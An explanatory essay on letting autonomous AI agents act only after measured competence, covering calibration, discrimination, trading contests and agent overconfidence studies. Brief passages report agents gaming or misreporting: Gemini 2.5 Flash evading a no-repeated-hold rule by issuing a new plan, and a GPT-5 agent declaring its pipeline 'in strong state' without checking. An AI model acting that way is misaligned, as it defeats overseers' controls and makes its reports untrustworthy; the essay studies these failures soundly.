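# Letting autonomous agents act only after they have shown competence, and what this costs in learning

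## What does it mean to make an agent prove its competence before it may act?

An autonomous agent is software that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and takes them without a person directing each step. Many current agents run on large language models and can edit code, send messages, issue refunds or trade shares. Some designers at first let an agent only predict, propose or practise, and allow its actions to take effect once its results have met a measured standard. They enforce this with a gate, which is a rule outside the agent's control that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead.

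Requiring an agent to prove its competence before it may act assumes that what it can do and what it is allowed to do are separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as something developers choose rather than an automatic result of ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. The requirement links the two by making permission depend on evidence of ability.

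### The parts of a gate

For example, an agent might forecast each trading day whether a share's price will rise or fall by 1%. For simplicity, we assume the price always does one or the other. The agent gives each forecast a probability and proposes a trade, buying the share if it expects a rise and betting against it if it expects a fall. Opening and closing the position, called a round trip, costs 0.2%.

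The gate keeps the agent's proposed trades from reaching the market until the agent has met a standard, such as a certain share of correct forecasts over a certain number of days. Checking the forecasts requires a source of outcomes. This case is unusually easy because the closing price provides an outcome every day, whether or not the agent has traded. The gate also needs a fallback while it stays shut, which could be making no trades, following a known policy such as holding an index fund, or letting a person decide.

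Two older lines of research have much the same structure. In pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to classify, accepting more refusals in return for fewer errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work. A model with a reject option pairs a predictor with a rejector and returns either a prediction or a refusal. If it refuses, a human expert can take the case. In robotics and multi-agent systems, research on adjustable autonomy studies when control over a decision should change hands. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri and colleagues, 2002) describes this as arguably the basic problem of that field. The agent there typically decides for itself when to transfer control to a person, whereas a gate does not leave that choice to the agent.

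### What a gate can measure

The simplest candidate is accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true. For the trading agent, the required accuracy follows from the costs. A correct forecast earns 1% and a wrong one loses 1%, so an agent that is right with probability p earns on average p × 1% − (1 − p) × 1%, or (2p − 1) × 1%, before costs. Trading neither gains nor loses when this equals the cost of the round trip:

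(2p − 1) × 1% = 0.2%, so p = 60%.

This is the break-even accuracy. Requiring an agent only to beat a coin toss would let it trade at a loss. An agent that is right 55% of the time loses 0.1% per trade on average. If it stakes the same amount each day, it loses a quarter of that amount over 250 trading days.

The 60% break-even rate is specific to this example. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) gives a more general formula: the break-even hit rate is 1 ÷ (1 + payoff), where payoff is the average win divided by the average loss. With a net win of 0.8% and a net loss of 1.2%, the formula gives 60%. The four agents in that study had different break-even rates, and the two with the highest payoffs, 1.40 and 1.24, needed to be right only about 42% and 45% of the time. Yet those were the two that made no money or lost it. Agents tended to profit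 more the further their hit rate was above their own break-even rate, so a designer who copies an accuracy threshold from one agent to another may set it far too high or too low.

Many agents, such as those that draft letters or repair software, make no forecasts. For these, a gate can measure success at supervised tasks, where a person or a test checks each result before it takes effect. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, count how often a supervisor has to correct the output, and they require both a good record and a person's approval before the agent gains any autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sketches a different test, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a success threshold, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines the level of autonomy that suits it.

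A gate can also measure how well an agent judges its own chances of success. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 70% of the forecasts it makes with 70% confidence should come true. Calibration differs from accuracy. In an example from LessWrong's *Calibration*, someone who is right 60% of the time and always 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, while someone who is right 90% of the time and 99% sure is much more accurate but less well calibrated. If a gate uses a confidence threshold, the threshold is meaningful only if the agent is well calibrated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical software team that lets an agent block any code change it is more than 85% sure contains a bug. If the agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time, nearly half of the changes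 blocked on those warnings are sound.

The usual single number for the quality of probability forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Suppose the trading agent puts the probability of a price rise at 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on four days, and the price rises only on the first and last. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.16. A forecaster who said 0.5 every day would have scored 0.25. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

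### The forecaster who always says the same thing

Good calibration takes surprisingly little skill. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, considered rain forecasts for ten days, three of which turned out wet. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by saying 30% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%. On today's scale, which halves Brier's original figures, the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.095 for the actual forecasts. For any event with base rate p (how often it occurs overall), the constant forecast scores p(1 − p).

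The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The definition in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as one half. A constant forecast produces only ties, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

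This happens with real agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language-model agent to state, at each step of a task in a text-based simulation, how likely it was to finish the task successfully. The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the training variant. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would also have scored 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate. The agent also became somewhat better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, with the AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

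A standard based on calibration alone would thus admit an agent whose confidence does not indicate which of its actions will fail. The distinction between calibration and discrimination also matters for judging progress. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

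### Judging a record or judging each action

A track-record gate lets an agent take a whole class of actions once its past results meet a standard. For example, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production.

A decision gate judges each proposed action separately, from the evidence for that action. In the formal model in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), the agent picks an action and reports a confidence r between 0 and 1. An approval function q(r) gives the probability that the action goes ahead, and in the simplest version it jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The agent earns nothing from an action that isn't approved. Deployed systems use cruder versions of this scheme. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run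 by themselves until a warning sign, such as confidence below a threshold, stops them and brings in a person. One rule in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of an agent that bets on future events, compares the agent's probability with the market price and allows a bet only when the probability is more than five percentage points higher.

The choice between the two can determine whether a useful agent is ever allowed to act. Suppose the share-trading agent is right 70% of the time on one day in four and 50% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is 55%, so a track-record gate set at 60% keeps it out of the market, which is the right result if it would otherwise trade every day. Now suppose the agent also identifies the good days in advance, stating 70% confidence on those days and 50% on the rest. A decision gate at 60% then lets it trade only on the good days, and those trades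 gain 0.2% each on average after costs. A second agent that is also right 55% of the time, but states 55% every day, would be equally well calibrated, yet neither gate would ever let it trade. The two agents' Brier scores (for the event that the day's forecast is correct) hardly differ, at 0.240 for the first and 0.2475 for the second.

A decision gate depends heavily on discrimination, and when discrimination is weak, the gate blocks many correct actions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a question-answering model with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. Cutting the model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also requires withholding 52% of the correct ones. A designer can combine the two gates, using the agent's record to check whether its stated 70% confidence is reliable and the threshold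 to decide which day-to-day proposals go ahead.

### The argument for gating

The first of the argument's four premises is that errors are harmful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions. When no one reviews the output before it takes effect, the same failure rate leads directly to damage. If mistakes were minor and easy to undo, letting the agent act and correcting it afterwards would usually be better than requiring it to prove its competence first.

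The argument also holds only if competence can be measured before the agent acts. Daily price forecasts meet this condition almost perfectly, since the actual price can be observed whether or not anyone trades. A negotiating agent is harder to test this way because nobody observes how the other party would have answered an offer the agent never made.

The next premise, that measured competence carries over to action, seems to be the most fragile of the four. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that has passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption can make that evidence inapplicable even though the agent has not changed. Shajari proposes narrowing the agent's permissions as the evidence lapses, for example from live trading to smaller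 positions, human approval of each order, or recommendations only. This addresses changing conditions, provided someone notices the change in time. It does less about the gap between forecasting a price and trading at it, which was there from the start.

Finally, what happens when the agent is not allowed to act must be tolerable. If the trading agent stays out of the market, its owner only misses some profit. But for an agent that controls a power grid during a fault, doing nothing may be the worst action available, so the gate's value depends on how well the person or older system that takes over handles the fault.

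If all four premises hold, an agent below the standard should wait. But the argument treats competence as a fixed quantity that the gate only measures, when an agent also learns by acting. Closing prices alone can show the trading agent whether its forecasts are right, but not whether its orders would have gone through at the price it expected. The evidence about an agent also depends on what it is allowed to do. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that agents earn authority step by step below a fixed limit, and observes that the authority an agent already holds constrains what it can demonstrate at each step. An agent may therefore never reach the limit, even if it would do well there.

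Machine learning distinguishes exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on present evidence, from exploration, which is taking an action partly to learn from its outcome, even though another looks better. An agent needs both, because it must explore to discover that a neglected option is good and exploit to use what it has learned. The trading system in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) combines the two. It sorts proposed trades into types and normally executes a trade only if that type's past win rate exceeds a threshold between 45% and 55%. With a fixed probability, 70% during training and 10% during testing, it executes the trade regardless of the record. Only executed trades count towards the win rate, so without these random exceptions, a type that fell below the threshold after early bad luck would never be traded again and its record could never recover.

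## Do autonomous agents act too often?

One argument for gates is that agents left to themselves act more often than their ability justifies. The standard benchmark is a study of people, Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), which covered 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Barber and Odean suggest that people trade so much because they are overconfident. In his summary of the study, the investment writer Steve LeCompte reports that the most active fifth fell short by 10.3% a year after adjusting for the kinds of shares they held. He attributes individual investors' poor results to trading costs.

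At 55% accuracy, the share-trading agent from the earlier example loses an average of 0.1% of the stake per trade after costs, so it loses 2.5% over 25 trades and 25% over 250. At 65% accuracy, it gains an average of 0.1% per trade, so 250 trades are better than 25. Trading often is harmful only when the expected gain per trade is less than the cost, and overtrading means making such trades.

An agent can overtrade even if some of its trades are good. One agent is right 70% of the time on one day in four and 50% of the time on the rest. If it trades only on its good days, it earns 12.5% of the stake in a year. If it trades every day, it loses 25% because of the fees on the other days. Another agent, which is right 55% of the time every day, loses just as much, but trading half as often would only halve its loss. It is therefore hard to tell from returns alone whether an agent's problem is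 how often it trades.

Small costs add up quickly when an agent trades often. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) estimates that a system trading daily loses 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year if each round trip costs 0.1% to 0.2%, multiplied over about 250 trading days. Few of the published systems it surveys account for such costs, and one system's advertised three-year return of 405% excludes them.

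### Contests with real money

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid, in the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena. All six had the same prompt. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, and could open, hold or close a position. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rise or fall, often with leverage (a position larger than the money put up for it).

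Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025) reports that the models overtraded in trial runs, taking quick, small gains that fees then erased. Trading costs dominated the results. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every position, encourage fewer and larger positions, introduce leverage and tie position size to the model's stated confidence. Leverage alone could not have solved the fee problem, since a percentage fee grows with the position just as the gain does. But Nof1 had already steered the models away from frequent trading before the public season.

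Four of the six still lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) lists the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared: $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* (2025) reports the same two winners but different losses for the other four. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30%.

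How often a model traded does not explain these results well. According to Protos, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, yet both lost heavily. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees, about a quarter of what it lost. Qwen won despite paying the most in fees, $1,654.

Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in US technology shares, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Azhang's announcement that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests. If so, the other seven models had two profitable results among 28. Grok placed 158 trades in its best contest. Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt, roughly a hundred a day.

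That comparison covers only one winner and one busy rival over two weeks, which is too short a time to separate skill from luck. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models buy and sell too often, mistime their trades and choose the wrong position sizes. The same article cites a blog, Flat Circle, that tracked 11 such arenas and found that the median model made money in only two.

### Fees explain only part of the losses

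A much larger record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading agents for the public. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) analyses two fleets. The first, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Its 3,505 accounts held users' own money, and each was managed by an agent running on the same Qwen model. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that people buy mainly to speculate. About every five minutes, each agent had to choose between buying, selling and observing.

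The agents made about 300,000 transactions in 7.5 million calls to the model, so they acted on only about 4% of calls. That still came to about 86 transactions per account in three weeks. Each token swap cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by nearly 5% before buying and reselling it broke even. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The share of opportunities an agent takes is therefore a poor guide to whether it overtrades, because an agent consulted every five minutes can decline to trade nearly every time and still trade too much.

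The second fleet, DXAP, began trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid in June 2026. It included several hundred agents that users had set up, with about 100 active at a time. Most had simulated accounts of $10,000 and traded at live prices. Barton and colleagues compared them with human retail traders on the same exchange. The win rates, holding times and returns in the table cover the four days to 15 August, and the share of profitable accounts covers a week.

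| Measure | DXAP agents | Human retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |

The agents held their positions for about as long as the people did, and they seem to have traded no more often. The agents' 353 round trips in the comparison average about three per account active that week, and the human traders averaged at least as many. A faster pace alone therefore cannot explain the agents' worse results. The human traders are a demanding comparison because they were sampled from a leaderboard, but a weak one because they may themselves trade too much, on an exchange built for leveraged speculation.

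Fees account for just under a third of the fleet's losses. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at a common fee of 0.055% for each purchase or sale. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. The simulation left out slippage (the gap between the price an agent expects and the price it gets) and the periodic funding payments on perpetual futures, so real trading costs would probably have been higher. But the $148,000 loss without fees shows that the agents were choosing or managing their trades badly. Making fewer trades of the same quality would have reduced the loss but not produced a profit.

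Fees matter more for an agent with a small real advantage. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, the trading company Hygentra reports on four of its own agents. The most active made 1,507 trades, and a round-trip fee of 0.09% turned its average gain of about 0.047% per trade into a loss of 0.043%. The least active made 178 trades and gained 0.836% per trade. It also followed a different strategy, holding positions for a median of 57 hours instead of three, so the difference in returns reflects more than how often the agents traded. Most of these trades were simulated too.

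### Selection, size and exits

DX Research Group's record shows that the DXAP agents lost the rest of the money by choosing contracts poorly. Their prompt listed nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. These made up 46.5% of the agents' entries, compared with 8.9% under random choice. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer, which was in the prompt, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not. They also favoured contracts whose price had just jumped, and the ones they chose among these did worse over the next hour than random picks would have.

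Market conditions also had almost no effect on how much the agents borrowed, which depended largely on the users' risk setting. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was exactly 5 in every group. Between the calmest group and the most volatile, the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%, and liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions to 4.3%. In a liquidation, the exchange closes a leveraged position because losses have used up too much of its collateral.

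The researchers tried to restrain the agents by requiring them to work out and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and they chose the same position sizes whether they did or not. Of the positions for which they stated the distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents stated it mainly when they were already taking an aggressive position, so the difference does not show that stating it caused liquidations. The result suggests that an agent can recite a risk without acting on it, and the researchers recommend putting limits in the software that places orders. This supports gates in general, though a cap on leverage would address the problem more directly than a test of forecasting skill.

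The agents also exited positions poorly. Within a day of opening, 43.2% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point, but about half of these closed at a loss. Replacing the agents' exits with a rule that automatically closed positions at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. However, none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable.

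*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on football betting, suggests similar causes. It had five models bet through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season five times each. The models could build statistical forecasts from decades of results and odds. The bookmakers' margin was 5.3%, so a bettor with no advantage would expect to lose about 5% of each stake. All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% of their starting funds for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

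| Bettor | Average number of bets | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 39 | +5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | −11.2% |
| GLM-5 | 221 | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 178 | −89.6% |

Models that placed fewer bets had better results, except for Kimi. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets, never used it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Grady and colleagues identify poor prediction as the main cause of the losses. On the bets the models placed, their probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the bookmakers' odds. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its statistical model showed an implausible advantage but followed the model anyway.

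The human analyst, who had two years' experience with football models, tested about 260 possible predictors and kept fewer than ten. The analyst placed few bets because of this strictness. However, the profit is weak evidence of skill, because by the analyst's own probabilities the strategy would lose money 38% of the time over 39 bets. The rules also affected how many bets the models placed, since an agent had to place at least one bet of a penny or more every matchday.

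### Would trading less have helped?

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between turnover and skill, using share trading. Ten language models managed simulated portfolios of large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with company names and dates hidden so that the models could not rely on remembered prices. Eighteen conventional machine-learning models, trained on earlier market data, traded under the same rules. Turnover here is the total value of purchases and sales in a year divided by the portfolio's value.

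| Model | Annual turnover | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | +61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | +58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 101 | +8.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85 | −24.2% |
| XGBoost (conventional) | 102 | +66.4% |
| Index, bought and held | 0 | +36.9% |

Among the ten language models, those that traded more did much worse. The four with turnover above 70 had the four lowest returns, and the rank correlation between turnover and return was −0.73. Across the 18 conventional models, that correlation was almost exactly zero. XGBoost, which predicts by combining many decision trees, traded as heavily as Gemini 3.1 Pro and earned eight times as much. It could trade heavily and still do well because its predictions were good enough.

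The simulation charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so a turnover of 100 cost roughly 10% a year. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro paid about 19 percentage points more in fees than GPT-5.5 over the whole period, and its return was 53 points lower, so fees again explain about a third of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much each model gained or lost by its choice of individual shares, after allowing for general market movements and broad investing styles. Their formula has no term for fees. The four busiest models lost between 38 and 78 points through their choices, and none of the other six lost more than 15. The models that traded most were also the worst at picking shares, so their high turnover may have been largely a symptom of poor judgement.

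DX Research Group has further evidence linking frequency to harm, though it is hard to interpret. Positions held for less than an hour had a median return of −0.15%, while those held for a day or more gained 0.23%. But a leveraged position that goes wrong tends to close early, so losses can cause short holding times as well as result from them. Of the 205 liquidations among the 6,400 positions, 128 involved agents that followed price momentum at the highest of five trading-frequency settings. These agents held only about 11% of the positions, so nearly one in five of theirs ended in liquidation. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings did. However, users chose the settings, and someone who asks for the fastest trading may also want the most risk.

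Separating the effect of frequency from that of skill requires changing only how often the same agent acts. Barton and colleagues came closest to this when they compared prompts. A prompt that urged restraint scored better than the alternatives and made the agents intervene least often. Across the prompts, the correlation between the intervention rate and the score was −0.72. The researchers call this result provisional and want to repeat it on new data because they have had to retract similar findings before.

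Models that trade about equally often can also differ in profit. In *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), language models write the code for a trading strategy instead of deciding each trade. Their financial results differed clearly, although all the models made a similar number of trades, typically between about 50 and 250.

More capable models have not yet shown a clear advantage in these decisions. In June 2026, DX Research Group replayed 416 situations from its live trading to three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On average, each fell short of the best achievable result by about 2.6%, with no measurable difference between them. Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest of the three. The replay compared single decisions in fixed situations, so it cannot show whether one model would trade less than another over weeks.

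### Agents that hold back

Some agents are cautious unless their owners push them to take risks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, built a trading agent on Claude and gave it $100,000 in simulated money. It kept choosing large, stable companies, and he had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades. After he adjusted it to his taste, it returned about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500, but was at times down as much as 22%. This is one person's experience, but it shows that some of the risk-taking attributed to agents comes from their owners.

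Models have also held back in controlled tests. In one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. KellyBench required a bet on every matchday because its designers feared that agents would otherwise abstain. During development of Alpha Arena, Nof1 tried a version that forbade more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash evaded the limit by issuing a new trading plan, then resumed holding. In the main contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept one bitcoin position through 443 consecutive evaluations, following its original exit plan.

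Inactivity can also be a malfunction. In another KellyBench run, Kimi K2.5 placed no bets for 18 matchdays because it mistakenly treated the season as over. A gate that rewards taking few actions would count this failure in the agent's favour.

An agent's pace often depends as much on its instructions and settings as on its model. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest activity setting traded on 1.51% of their turns, or 3.95% when their owners had written insistent instructions to trade. In DXAP, written instructions often overrode the frequency setting altogether. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, likewise attributes many costly failures to the prompts, controls and checks around the model. Commercial incentives also favour activity. The Los Angeles Times points out that exchanges earn money from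 trading volume, and that several have made it easier for agents to place orders.

Restraint is useful only if an agent holds back when it has little information, and the evidence that agents do this is mixed. Zhu and colleagues gave the model Step-3.5-Flash a list of shares with no price data. When the real stock codes were visible, it traded on remembered information about the companies and lost a little money. When the codes were hidden, it sensibly kept all its money in cash. Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly the opposite in a test where both versions included price data. It made no trades on 20% of days when names and dates were visible. Hiding them gave it less information, yet the share of days without trades fell to 2% and its turnover more than tripled. Its prompt explicitly allowed it to hold cash if it found no advantage.

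## Do agents know how likely they are to succeed?

An agent can hold back at the right moments only if it can tell which tasks it is likely to complete and which it is likely to fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could do this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair or extend real software. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate copy of it estimated the probability of success before, during and after each attempt. The copy could read the code but not change it or see the test results.

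| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

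All three models greatly overestimated their chances. Before the attempt, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could barely differ between easy and hard tasks. After the attempt, they still averaged 77%, although Gemini solved only 22% of the tasks.

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. Each model's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, was slightly higher before the attempt than after it. The differences are within the margin of error, but one would expect seeing the work to clearly improve the scores. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case, the estimate before the attempt was 45% because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, but the code failed.

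Confidence usually fell during an attempt, but the drop seldom helped distinguish successes from failures. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks Claude solved than on tasks it failed, so a gate that stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same interval.

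Kaddour and colleagues also instructed the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, the agent's small change to the library catalogue OpenLibrary failed. The ordinary reviewer had put its chance of success at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and estimated 25%. Across all the tasks, the instruction lowered estimates by roughly 12 to 15 points and about doubled the cost of a review. GPT's estimates fell equally for successes and failures, so the instruction only made them more pessimistic. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failures, which suggests they were finding real faults, though the sample is too small to rule out chance.

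Comparing predictions from several models would not have exposed the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models have replaced these three, but overconfidence persists in later tests. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

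Transcripts in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) illustrate how overconfidence can last through a long task. Agents in this benchmark try to improve on the methods in published machine-learning papers. One GPT-5 agent, which was training software to control simulated robots, wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it had to beat. It made its optimistic remarks after changing code or launching jobs, without checking whether any of these had worked. In another run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, waited about eight hours for a training job that had crashed. It noticed that the log had stopped updating but attributed this to a delay in writing the file.

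### Correcting the numbers

Overconfidence makes a gate open too often. If the overconfidence is consistent, a designer can correct for it without changing the agent, by replacing each stated level of confidence with the agent's past success rate at that level.

Suppose two share-trading agents each make 400 forecasts. Both state 70% confidence in 300 of them and 90% in the other 100, and both are right 55% of the time. As before, they need to be right 60% of the time to break even.

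| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Agent A right | Agent B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 165 (55%) |
| 90% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 55 (55%) |
| All | 400 | 220 (55%) | 220 (55%) |

A gate set at 60% lets every trade through if it uses the stated numbers without correction. Either agent then loses an average of 0.1% of the stake per trade, or 40% over the 400 trades. Agent A is overconfident by 20 points at both levels. Remapping turns its 90% into 70% and its 70% into 50%, so the gate opens for only 100 trades. These earn an average of 0.2% of the stake each, or 20% in total. Remapping turns both of agent B's stated levels into 55%, which makes the agent perfectly calibrated but means the gate never opens.

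Remapping cannot help agent B, because B is no more likely to succeed when it is more confident. A correction that preserves the ranking of the forecasts does not change the AUROC, and it affects a gate in the same way as moving the threshold. For agent A, a threshold of 80% on the original numbers would have selected the same 100 trades.

GPT in the programming study resembles agent B. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into realistic ones. This cut GPT's calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success among similar estimates, from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding instruction had only reduced it to 0.30. But the corrected estimates still separated successes from failures little better than guessing. Calibration error doesn't measure that ability. GPT succeeded on 35% of the tasks, so giving every task a 35% chance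 would have produced no calibration error without distinguishing any task from another.

Other models rank their chances better. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, August 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Excluding problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, and it solved nine, or about 10%. The last column below replaces each stated chance with the share solved. It combines the top two groups because the highest contained only one problem.

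| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Remapped chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 | 18% |
| 80% or more | 9 | 83% | 3 | 33% |

A gate set at 50% would have allowed all 87 attempts using the stated probabilities, but none using the remapped ones. Remapping improves the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.084, but always forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093, so most of the improvement comes from accounting for how rare success is. The ranking is still useful for deciding what to attempt. The 26 problems rated at 70% or more included six of the nine that the model solved, so trying only those would have avoided 70% of the attempts and missed a third of the solutions. The remapped figures are rough because there were only nine successes, and several relied on the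 same method.

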